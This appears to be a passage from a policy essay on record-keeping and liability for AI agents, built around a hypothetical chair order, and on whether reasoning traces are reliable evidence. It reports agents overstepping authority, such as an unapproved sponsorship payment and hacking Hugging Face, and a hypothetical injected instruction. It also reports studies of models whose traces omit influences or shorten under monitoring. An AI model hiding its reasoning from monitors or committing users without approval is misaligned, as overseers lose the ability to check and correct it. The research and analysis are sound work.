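| Offer | €40 a chair | €40 a chair; bulk quantity 500 | €40 a chair | €40 a chair |
| Command | Order 500 | Order 500 | Order 50 | Order 50 |
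| Basket | 500 chairs, €20,000 | 500 chairs, €20,000 | 500 chairs, €20,000 | 50 chairs, €2,000 |
| Confirmation and receipt | 500 chairs, €20,000 | 500 chairs, €20,000 | 500 chairs, €20,000 | 500 chairs, €20,000 |

In the developer's case, the agent's software typed "50" in front of a zero that was already in the quantity box. The misleading seller counted each chair in the basket as a pack of ten and did not disclose this before payment. If the seller had instead hidden text on the page telling agents to order 500, and the agent had obeyed, the developer might share the blame.

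Agents make mistakes with order forms. In a test that *Anchor* (2026) describes, an agent worked out that existing stock covered an order, created a purchase order anyway, and noticed that changing the quantity had not updated the amount. Checking the saved form before confirming would catch such an error. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping details such as the shopping cart's contents before, during and after the agent uses it.

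An approval check could have stopped the order in every case except the misleading seller's, where the manager's screen would have shown the 50 chairs and €2,000 she expected. The manager shares the blame if she approved a screen showing 500 chairs and €20,000, and the deployer shares it if it had promised to ask her about anything above €5,000 and did not. If the check did not run, the log has to include an entry saying so, because a missing entry could also mean that the check ran and nobody recorded it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on information that the log omits, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many other events the log contains.

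Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes four questions for a court to answer from the log:

- Did a human set the overall goal?
- Do the agent's recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
- Was the act within the agent's permissions?
- Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, such as a legally binding commitment, without confirmation?

Yao applies them to an agent whose user asked it to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. Overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, and the user eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He had authorised the goal but not the payment, so Yao would look first at whoever let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. The same reasoning would protect the hotel in the deployer's and developer's cases.

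### A record of who was in control

Either the human or the ADS is driving a vehicle, and the vehicle can record when control passes between them. But several people and programs can contribute to one act by an AI agent. When an agent is asked to make a payment, for example, a manager may have set the goal and the deployer the limits, and the agent may have passed the payment to a second agent. Srinivasan (2026) points out that participants in the debate on AI liability assume a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, and that California's AB 316 adopts the same model.

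An agent's log should therefore record who asked for the act, what they permitted and who approved it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares European, American and Indian law on acting for someone else and advises recording the scope of an agent's authority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that when one agent gives work to another, the log should include the time, both agents' identities, the permissions, the outcome and a reference to the task that started the chain. The reference matters because the recording system that Nian and colleagues examined recorded which agent acted but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

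Payment companies are already building part of this record. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes a tamper-resistant record, developed by Mastercard with Google, that links the cardholder's identity, her instructions and the purchase. It could settle whether the manager asked for 50 chairs or 500. But *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) notes that signed payment records do not show that the items bought matched the request. People could still dispute whether a purchase met a request for "comfortable chairs for the terrace". *RAILS* (2026) would reduce such disputes by having the parties agree in advance on acceptance criteria and the evidence required.

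### Detailed recording around a trigger

A vehicle recorder saves detail around a collision because the collision shows which seconds matter and saving everything would cost too much. Neither reason applies to the chair order. No sensor detects a wrong order, and the hotel may not notice one until the lorry arrives. The cause may also lie much earlier in the run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) argues that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step that decided on it. A recording of the last few steps before payment would include the basket but could miss the deployer's rule on bulk quantities, which the agent received at the start.

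It would be better to log the whole run and use triggers to select which parts to keep longer. Large payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and permission changes would be suitable triggers, because software can recognise them before anyone knows whether they caused harm.

The recording itself takes little time. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) measured 23 microseconds per recorded step, or 0.008 per cent of the 0.3 seconds they assumed for a call to the model. In the system that Nian and colleagues examined, checking a tool call against the rules and writing a signed record typically took 8.3 milliseconds, or about 1.7 seconds over 200 calls.

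A complete log also makes replay possible. Chawla and Koul's software can rerun an incident entirely from the record, without calling the model, and produced identical results in 20 repetitions. Replay could reproduce a software error such as the stray zero. For exact replay, *Repair or Resample?* (2026) requires the same code and settings, and a record of every model response, tool result and outside input that affected the run. These may be divided among several companies.

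Investigators have to run the model again to test different instructions, as in the Mythos 5 replays. Hosted models can give different answers to the same input, so Shah measures how often a bad outcome occurs across many runs. If the agent ordered 500 chairs in 19 of 20 replays with the deployer's bulk rule, and in one of 20 without it, that would be strong evidence that the rule caused the order.

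### Evidence independent of the agent

The UN recorder saves images so that a human can see what the driving software missed. For an agent, the closest equivalent is the web page in its original form. Saving the page is easy, but the copy then comes from one side of the dispute. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues set out what different kinds of evidence can prove about a purchase:

| Evidence | What it can prove |
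|---|---|
| The agent's own record | That the agent reported seeing these terms |
| An offer signed by the seller | That the seller committed to these terms |
| A copy made by an independent witness | That the seller displayed these terms at a given time |
| The payment processor's receipt | The amount, recipient, time and status of the payment |

At the four large merchants they assessed in detail, every term they could establish before checkout rested on the agent's own record. The hotel would therefore have weak evidence against a misleading seller. The receipt would prove that the hotel paid €20,000, but only the agent's copy would show a basket of 50 chairs for €2,000. Depositing a digital fingerprint of that copy with an independent party would prove that nobody had altered the copy since, but not that the seller had displayed that basket.

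Problems can also arise after payment. In the simulated business of *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a supplier charged for a full order but shipped only part of it. No message listed both the ordered and delivered quantities, and the agent never compared its orders with what was in the warehouse.

Agents still have an advantage over cars here, because almost everything they do online passes through someone else's system. A bank or web host often has a record that the deployer cannot edit. However, these records lack an offer signed by the seller before the agent commits to it. Google's payment protocol requires this signature, but merchants can choose whether to adopt the protocol.

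### One named responsible organisation

Britain can insist on a named company because a vehicle needs authorisation before it may drive itself, whereas anyone can start an AI agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes "orphan" agents whose deployer has dissolved, died, become anonymous or never existed as a legal person. The paper proposes that agents be registered to a responsible legal person before they can do business. This could work for purchases if banks and payment networks turned away unregistered agents. It would do little to stop an agent from publishing lies or breaking into a server, because the agent can do those things without anyone's permission.

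Naming a company does not decide how several companies should share a loss. Yao compares a user who sets only the goal to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes the serious objection that, if liability depended on control, an operator could escape it by failing to control its agent. It also discusses Kolt's proposal to divide liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. Kolt's approach gives better incentives, but a victim could wait years while companies argue about who could best have prevented the harm.

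A rule closer to British motor insurance would make the deployer pay first and then recover the money from the developer or seller. The 450 unwanted chairs cost €18,000, and a small deployer could not afford many such mistakes without insurance. Yao reports that insurers have begun to sell AI liability cover, and suggests lower premiums for agents with good logs and confirmation steps. Insurance priced this way is a more realistic start than licensing every agent.

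### Retention until claims expire

A crash has a known date, and the time limits for injury claims are fairly short, so a legislature can set a fixed retention period for the data, such as the 39 months proposed in Britain. Losses caused by AI agents are often financial and can go unnoticed, and most contract claims in England expire only after six years.

Companies have kept data for much shorter periods. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years after it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. If the agent orders the chairs on 3 March and the hotel's accountant first questions the payment 119 days later, on 30 June, a 30-day log will already have been deleted on 2 April.

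Keeping every word for six years would be excessive. The deployer could keep the eight entries until claims expire and delete the rest after a year unless somebody gives notice of a claim. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly suggests retention rules that distinguish routine interactions from evidence that regulators need. In the chairs example, the eight entries contain little more personal information than a file of invoices. An agent that handles medical letters would need stricter limits.

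### Access for victims and insurers

The German right to information works because an injured person usually knows which vehicle hit her and can ask its keeper about that one event. A person harmed by an agent may not know that an agent was involved, let alone who ran it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that the model provider has full access to the system, the deployer has partial access, and an outside investigator may have to work from its visible behaviour alone.

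A workable right to see the records would cover one transaction or one run. The victim would ask the deployer, which would have to get any entries it lacks from the developer. The hotel should receive all eight entries, but a seller accused of misleading the agent could respond with only the offer, command and basket. Mastercard's system uses this kind of selective disclosure, giving each party only the details it needs.

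People who never had an account with the company also need a way to complain. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) asks for public documentation of who may challenge an agent's act, the minimum evidence a challenger needs, who reviews the challenge, and what a challenger can do if they cannot see the log.

Access to logs is more important for AI agents than for British vehicles because no insurer has to pay an agent's victim first. Cost also limits who can use the logs. An expert who charges €300 an hour and needs 20 hours to interpret a log would cost the hotel €6,000, a third of its loss. A standard extract could reduce the work to an hour or two.

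### Penalties for missing or misleading records

If the law lists what a vehicle's log must contain, a claimant can prove that the log is incomplete. No such list exists for most AI agents, so the law would have to define a minimum log before it could impose penalties for incomplete ones. Operators of AI agents also generally have no permit that regulators could revoke, which leaves much of the enforcement to civil courts.

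Yao would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of defective design. Courts could also either infer that the missing evidence was unfavourable or shift the burden of proof. The party that controlled the logging would bear the consequences. Yao recognises that the company most likely to face liability also keeps the main evidence, and the proposal addresses this conflict of interest.

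When a log entry is missing, the court should draw an inference only about what that entry would have shown, as in the Expert Group's proposal. If the log has no record of an approval check, the court should presume that nobody asked the manager, but not that the agent misread the quantity. If the developer's software never recorded the agent's commands, the court shouldn't hold that gap against a small deployer. Falsifying a log deserves a separate penalty, and Britain's offences on safety information are a good model.

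### Incident reports and no-blame investigation

Serious vehicle crashes are hard to hide, and accident inspectors have legal powers to collect evidence. Serious failures by most AI agents are easier to hide, and no inspectors have similar powers to investigate them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, although established high-risk industries have them. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A reporting system for agents therefore has to accept reports from users and outsiders as well as companies.

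Technology companies proposed a voluntary system called SAFE in August 2026. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. They would publish preliminary facts within 30 days when appropriate, and report on their fixes within 90. They would also report certain near misses and preserve evidence such as tool calls and permissions. Believing that an environment was simulated would not remove the duty to report, so the duty would have covered the Claude incidents in 2026.

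The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* promises "learning rather than blame", but a voluntary group cannot protect its members from lawsuits. A newsletter by the company TinyFish contrasts SAFE with the US aviation safety reporting system, in which NASA holds the reports and removes names, and people who report receive immunity from enforcement. Without similar protection, company lawyers will probably advise their clients to say as little as possible.

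A statute could bar claimants from using the incident report and staff interviews in court but still let them obtain the original log. Staff could then speak openly to investigators, and claimants would keep the log as evidence.

### The case for broad logging

Nobody can know in advance which log entry will matter. In the deployer's version of the chair order, the decisive evidence is a standing instruction that somebody may have written months earlier, so a log of only the purchase would omit it.

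*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to record inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected. The UN's vehicle recorder stores no comparable information about planning.

Lost evidence is also hard to replace. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text each agent generates, so that an investigator can later work out which agent wrote what. After the researchers removed all the agents' identities, the method correctly attributed 21 to 25 per cent of the text, compared with at most about 4 per cent for the alternatives. That might help an engineer look for a fault, but it is too inaccurate for a court to rely on when deciding a claim.

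### The case against

In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners who worked with algorithmic systems. In 47 per cent of cases, their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Twenty-three respondents said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping, and 16 per cent said their organisation had to record information it would rather not keep. One respondent described people changing data in bulk to meet their targets, then changing it back after an audit.

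A recording duty can therefore produce surveillance and, at worst, false records. The survey is limited evidence about agents, because it relied on an online panel and covered algorithmic systems in general. It also found that 50 of the 58 people who reported changes in their organisation considered them positive.

Surveillance could be worse with office agents, whose logs show what each employee asked for and when. A complete log also endangers people outside the company. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that such a log may combine personal data with details of access credentials, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* rejects the assumption that the most extensive logging is always desirable.

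Storing records costs a small deployer little. Deciding what to record, securing the records and answering requests for them cost much more, and a business with ten orders a month cannot spread that cost over many customers. The Singapore Consensus offers a sensible division of labour in which developers build the logging, deployers configure and protect it, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keeps the records consistent across companies.

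Broad duties could also encourage companies to keep as little as the wording allows. TinyFish observes that model providers limit what they keep to reduce legal exposure, while hosting companies see detailed logs as a storage cost and a legal risk. A short compulsory list would weaken this incentive because every company would have to keep the same entries.

These objections are convincing against a duty to keep everything, but much weaker against a duty to keep the eight entries, most of which a careful business would keep anyway. However, if the model orders 500 chairs for no visible reason, the short log will show which step went wrong but not why. That seems acceptable for a furniture order, but an agent that can damage a power grid or break into other people's systems should have a full log with a long retention period.

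### Ranking the duties

The ranking below depends on how many of the conditions that support each duty for vehicles also hold for AI agents, and on how much new law or cooperation the duty would need.

| Rank | Duty | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record of who was in control | Software can record instructions, permissions and approvals now |
| 2 | Retention until claims expire | Text is cheap to keep, though privacy limits how much |
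| 3 | Penalty for missing or misleading records | Courts can already draw inferences, but need a minimum log to judge against |
| 4 | Access for victims and insurers | Needs a new right and a way to protect other people's data |
| 5 | Independent evidence | Banks and sellers hold records, but few offers carry a signature |
| 6 | Incident reports and no-blame investigation | Needs an independent body and legal protection for reports |
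| 7 | One named responsible organisation | Needs registration, which many agents could evade |
| 8 | Detailed recording around a trigger | Agents have no equivalent of a collision, and logging the whole run is affordable |

The duty to name one organisation ranks seventh, which is the most debatable placement on the list. It could help victims more than any other duty, and it would rank near the top for agents that already need someone's permission to act. For example, a stock exchange could refuse orders from any trading agent without a named and insured operator. But the same rule would be almost impossible to enforce against an anonymous agent running on a rented server.

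## Whether an agent's explanation of itself can serve as evidence

In the chair order, a minimum log shows that the agent issued a command for 500 chairs, but not why. The reasoning trace might contain a sentence such as "500 is the bulk quantity, so each chair will cost less". The developer's lawyer would want to cite that sentence in court, because it points to the deployer's standing instruction. Its weight as evidence depends on whether such text reflects what drove the model. Experiments since 2025 suggest that both cases are common and that a reader usually can't tell them apart.

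### Record, explanation and justification

A record establishes what happened, such as the agent ordering 500 chairs at 10:42. An explanation identifies what produced the order, such as a bulk rule, if the agent would have ordered 50 without it. A justification gives a reason the order was acceptable, such as long-run savings for the hotel. The sentence about the bulk quantity might be a true explanation, or it might be a justification that the model generated for a number it had misread.

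Liability law mostly requires a record of what a machine did rather than the machine's explanation. Under strict liability, the victim has to connect the harm to the machine but does not have to show why it acted as it did. Under fault liability, the court decides for itself whether a person or company took reasonable care, so the machine's justification has no authority. Product liability comes closest to needing an explanation, because the claimant must link a defect to the damage. Even then, a court can often infer a defect from what the machine detected and did, so a vehicle recorder without planning data is still useful.

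Explanations matter more when several companies might share the blame. The deployer should probably bear the €18,000 loss if the bulk rule caused the order, but the developer should if the model misread the quantity.

### Two European rights to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment in Case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which personal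 data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but it could be appropriate to state how far different data would have changed the result.

A law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, adds that a detailed description of every step would not be enough either, because it is not concise and intelligible. A company that only sent a rejected customer a long reasoning trace would therefore fail the test. It might also fail because the trace may not describe the procedure the system actually applied. Stating how different data would have changed the result is more promising, because the company can find that out by running the system again with, say, a higher income, without relying on the trace.

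A company cannot refuse access simply by invoking trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not automatically bar access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The second right is in the EU AI Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system from the Act's list of sensitive uses, other than critical infrastructure, and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article has no trade-secret procedure, but it allows exceptions under EU or national law. It applies only where EU law doesn't already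 provide the same right, so it mostly fills gaps that the GDPR leaves.

The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 would start to apply. The 2026 amendments postponed the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The right therefore seems to exist already but, like the Act's duty to report serious incidents, it probably has little effect until the high-risk rules apply.

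| Person | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer refused a contract by an automated credit check | Yes | Only for anything the GDPR does not cover |
| Applicant whom a recruiter rejects after reading an AI ranking | Uncertain, because a human took the decision | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
| Cyclist hit by a robotaxi | Probably not | No |
| Hotel that receives 500 chairs | No, because the GDPR protects individuals | No, because the purchasing agent is not high-risk |

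The cyclist's lawyer could argue that she has a right to an explanation because failing to brake was an automated decision that significantly affected her. The argument is weak, since that right concerns decisions about a person, such as whether to lend to them. The AI Act won't help her because it leaves vehicles mostly to vehicle law. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) describes the right to explanation as often a prerequisite for claiming compensation. That is true for a job applicant who suspects discrimination, but most people harmed by an agent would gain more from a court order to disclose its log.

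### Tests with planted hints

Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning traces is the starting point for most later work. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends its method. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one answer, such as a supposed expert's opinion. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly influenced it. The researchers then check whether the trace mentions the hint.

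Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models' reasoning traces disclose the hints they follow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases in which it had followed one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so detail in a trace is not evidence that the trace is complete.

Young ran similar tests on 12 models whose weights are public, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Models mentioned the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of these cases, depending on the model. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Models that were falsely told they had chosen the same answer before acknowledged this in their traces in only 35.5 per cent of cases, compared with 79.4 per cent for a hint that came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

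These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Two ways of grading the same traces gave overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. An expert witness therefore could not honestly give a court one figure for how reliable traces are.

Young also ran a rough keyword search, which found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers that users see. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A deployer that keeps only the agent's messages to its user would therefore lose much of the evidence about what influenced the agent.

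Hints in an exam are artificial, so Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, offer a useful comparison. They tested seven reasoning models on tasks closer to an office agent's work, such as choosing a flight, rating a job applicant or ranking a patient's urgency. To each task they added an irrelevant casual remark, such as the patient's mention that Mercury was in retrograde. In the everyday choices, a second AI system, told which remark to look for, detected the remark's influence in only 16 per cent of the traces where it had changed the choice. Instructing the models to concentrate on practical factors cut that to 5 per cent, though the remark still changed their choices. A deployer that wrote such an instruction could unintentionally make its agent's traces less informative.

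### Why traces leave things out

Training does little to make models' accounts of themselves accurate. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) explains that developers typically reward traces that lead to correct answers, without checking that the reasoning in them is valid. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) studied nine open-weight models and found that they often settled on an answer internally well before the trace reached it. The rest of the trace narrated a decision already made, but a judge may mistake it for careful deliberation.

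Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which a trace can mislead:

- The model writes a plausible argument for an answer it has already reached.
- The model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words do not reflect that computation.
- The wording carries hidden information that a human reader cannot see.

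Each needs its own test, and no leading developer publishes a full set. A hint test mainly detects the first.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so hint tests may understate how informative traces are. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written reasoning to do the task. Duzan and Stickland's results partly support this. When a model had to combine several scattered facts before the remark could influence it, the second AI system's detection rate rose from 12 to 51 per cent, though it still missed about half the cases.

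The newest models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is better than its predecessor at controlling its trace and less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found no sign of hidden codes, and most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Davies and Bearman report that Google found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, although its traces remained legible.

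### What silence in a trace is worth

Suppose the hotel claims that a seller's boast, "trusted by Europe's best hotels", led the agent to choose an expensive supplier, but the trace mentions only delivery times. Before reading the trace, the court thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. The table shows how likely the court should consider the claim after reading the trace, assuming that a model never mentions an influence that was absent.

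| How often the model mentions a real influence | Example | Chance that the boast mattered, given no mention |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Everyday choices with the practical-factors instruction | 49% |
| 25% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with exam hints | 43% |
| 69.7% | Average of Young's 12 models | 23% |
| 89.9% | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the best of the 12 | 9% |

In the first two rows, the absence of the boast from the trace is nearly worthless as evidence. In the last row, its absence is good evidence for the seller, but only if the rate measured on an exam also holds for purchasing, which nobody has shown. A mention is much stronger evidence. If the trace contained "this seller is trusted by the best hotels, so I will pay more", the court would have good reason to suspect that the boast mattered, though the sentence could still be narration.

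Testimony is therefore a poor analogy for a trace. Lawyers can question a human witness, and a court can punish the witness for lying. Questioning a model afterwards is no substitute, because its answer is newly generated text rather than a record of the original decision. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models did not acknowledge their traces' influence even when the traces had shaped the output. Replay is the closest equivalent to cross-examination. An investigator can delete the boast, rerun the agent and check whether it still chooses the expensive supplier.

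### Cars that write down their reasons

Some driving software now writes a reason before it plans a path. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model trained to state causes and align them with its driving. The British company Wayve has also built models that comment on their own driving. Wayve's LingoQA benchmark grades a model's answers about road scenes, but *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that LingoQA doesn't measure how those answers relate to the manoeuvre.

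The reason a driving model gives may not match what the car does, or it may match without having affected the car's action. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested for both problems. They compared the stated direction, left or right, with the planned path, then rewrote the reason and observed whether the path changed. Nguyen and colleagues at Uber ran similar tests in a simulator. The table combines the findings of both studies.

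| Model | Does the reason match the manoeuvre? | Does changing the reason's meaning change the manoeuvre? |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 (Nvidia) | Direction matched in 71 of 155 scenes | Yes |
| Alpamayo-R1 (Nvidia) | Direction matched in 59 of 121 scenes | Yes, but less consistently |
| AutoVLA | Direction matched in 253 of 276 scenes across two datasets | Only slightly |
| ORION | Stated speed change usually matched | Hardly at all |

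The Nvidia models did no better than chance on direction. The test may underrate them, because it scored direction by the side on which the path ended. On a right-hand bend, a car that moves slightly left within its lane could still end up on the right.

ORION is the more instructive case for a court because its reasons look trustworthy. Nguyen and colleagues took a reason that made ORION slow down and shuffled its words into nonsense, but the effect was almost the same. Repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled the effect. A judge who compared the written reason with the manoeuvre would have found that they matched, and might have wrongly concluded that the reason explained the manoeuvre.

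With Alpamayo-1.5, the text did influence how the car drove. When researchers inserted a statement that the road was clear, the simulated car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials. Without that statement, it always stopped. The simulator differed from the model's training data, so the effect may be weaker on real roads. Still, text that controls the car is better evidence of why it acted, but a mistake in that text can cause a crash.

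Written reasons may be more useful as evidence of what the software detected. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object from the camera images, the models stopped citing it. But ORION described things that were not there in 60 to 72 per cent of the pedestrian tests, compared with 3 to 21 per cent for the Nvidia models. Images and a list of detected objects are safer evidence where they exist.

Developers are also building monitors that compare the system's written reason with the car's path while it drives. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests such monitors on 150 examples from Alpamayo 1.5, and *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that some can reject a mismatch. A time-stamped entry for each mismatch would be worth keeping because it would show that the reason and the path conflicted before a crash, and no one would have to decide whether the reason was true.

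### Keep the traces, or ignore them?

One argument for keeping traces is that they often help. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which has contributors from several rival laboratories, calls readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for AI safety. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI believes a system monitoring traces would probably have caught its agents' hacking of the company Hugging Face if it had been running. Traces are also cheap to store, like the rest of an agent's log.

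The opposing view is that liability should rest on inputs, actions and outcomes. The hotel's loss is the same whatever the agent wrote, and the instruction, offer, command and receipt are harder to dispute than its explanation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) supports part of this view. It warns against assuming that a trace is evidence just because it exists, and adds that even a faithful trace can contain bad reasoning.

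The more serious objection is that using traces in court could make them less reliable as evidence. If one damaging sentence can cost a developer millions, the developer has a reason to train its models not to write such sentences. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in traces pressures models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour. A developer could also favour designs that do more reasoning without text. Models may even react directly to being monitored. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding that telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its trace disproportionately.

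This objection is a convincing argument against making liability depend on traces, but a much weaker one against keeping them. A duty to store traces need not change the model's prompt. The danger comes mainly from the developer's training choices, which depend on what a court can do with the traces. Ignoring traces altogether would also deprive investigators of their best guide to which replays to run.

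### Limited weight in practice

The sensible compromise is to retain traces and restrict what they can prove.

| What the court has | Weight it deserves |
|---|---|
| A trace that names a cause, which replay or other records confirm | Strong |
| A damaging sentence with nothing to confirm it | Enough to justify further investigation, but not to establish liability |
| An innocent reason with nothing to confirm it | Little |
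| No mention of the alleged cause | Almost none, unless tests on similar tasks show that the model usually mentions such causes |
| The agent's answer when somebody questions it later | Almost none |

The second row protects developers who leave candid traces as they are, and the third prevents developers from benefiting if they train models to write flattering ones. Developers would still have some incentive to clean up traces, since a damaging sentence can start an expensive investigation. The law should therefore require developers to disclose whether they trained the model on the content of its traces. A court could then discount traces from a model whose developer had rewarded it for sounding careful.

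In the chair order, the expert would use the sentence about the bulk quantity as a reason to start with replays that leave out the deployer's rule. If the agent still ordered 500 in those replays, the sentence was probably a justification, and the developer would be responsible for the mistake.

Deployers should keep traces for as long as the rest of the detailed log. They should store the raw text, or at least state in the record that the stored copy is a summary. Duzan and Stickland received only summaries for the Claude models they tested, and a claimant would often receive only summaries too.

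Developers have a fair reason to guard the raw text, because competitors could use it to train their own models. Davies and Bearman would limit access to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and independent evaluators. A court could appoint one of them as its expert. Any remaining dispute could follow the procedure in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The developer would give the whole trace to the judge, who would decide which parts the hotel may read.
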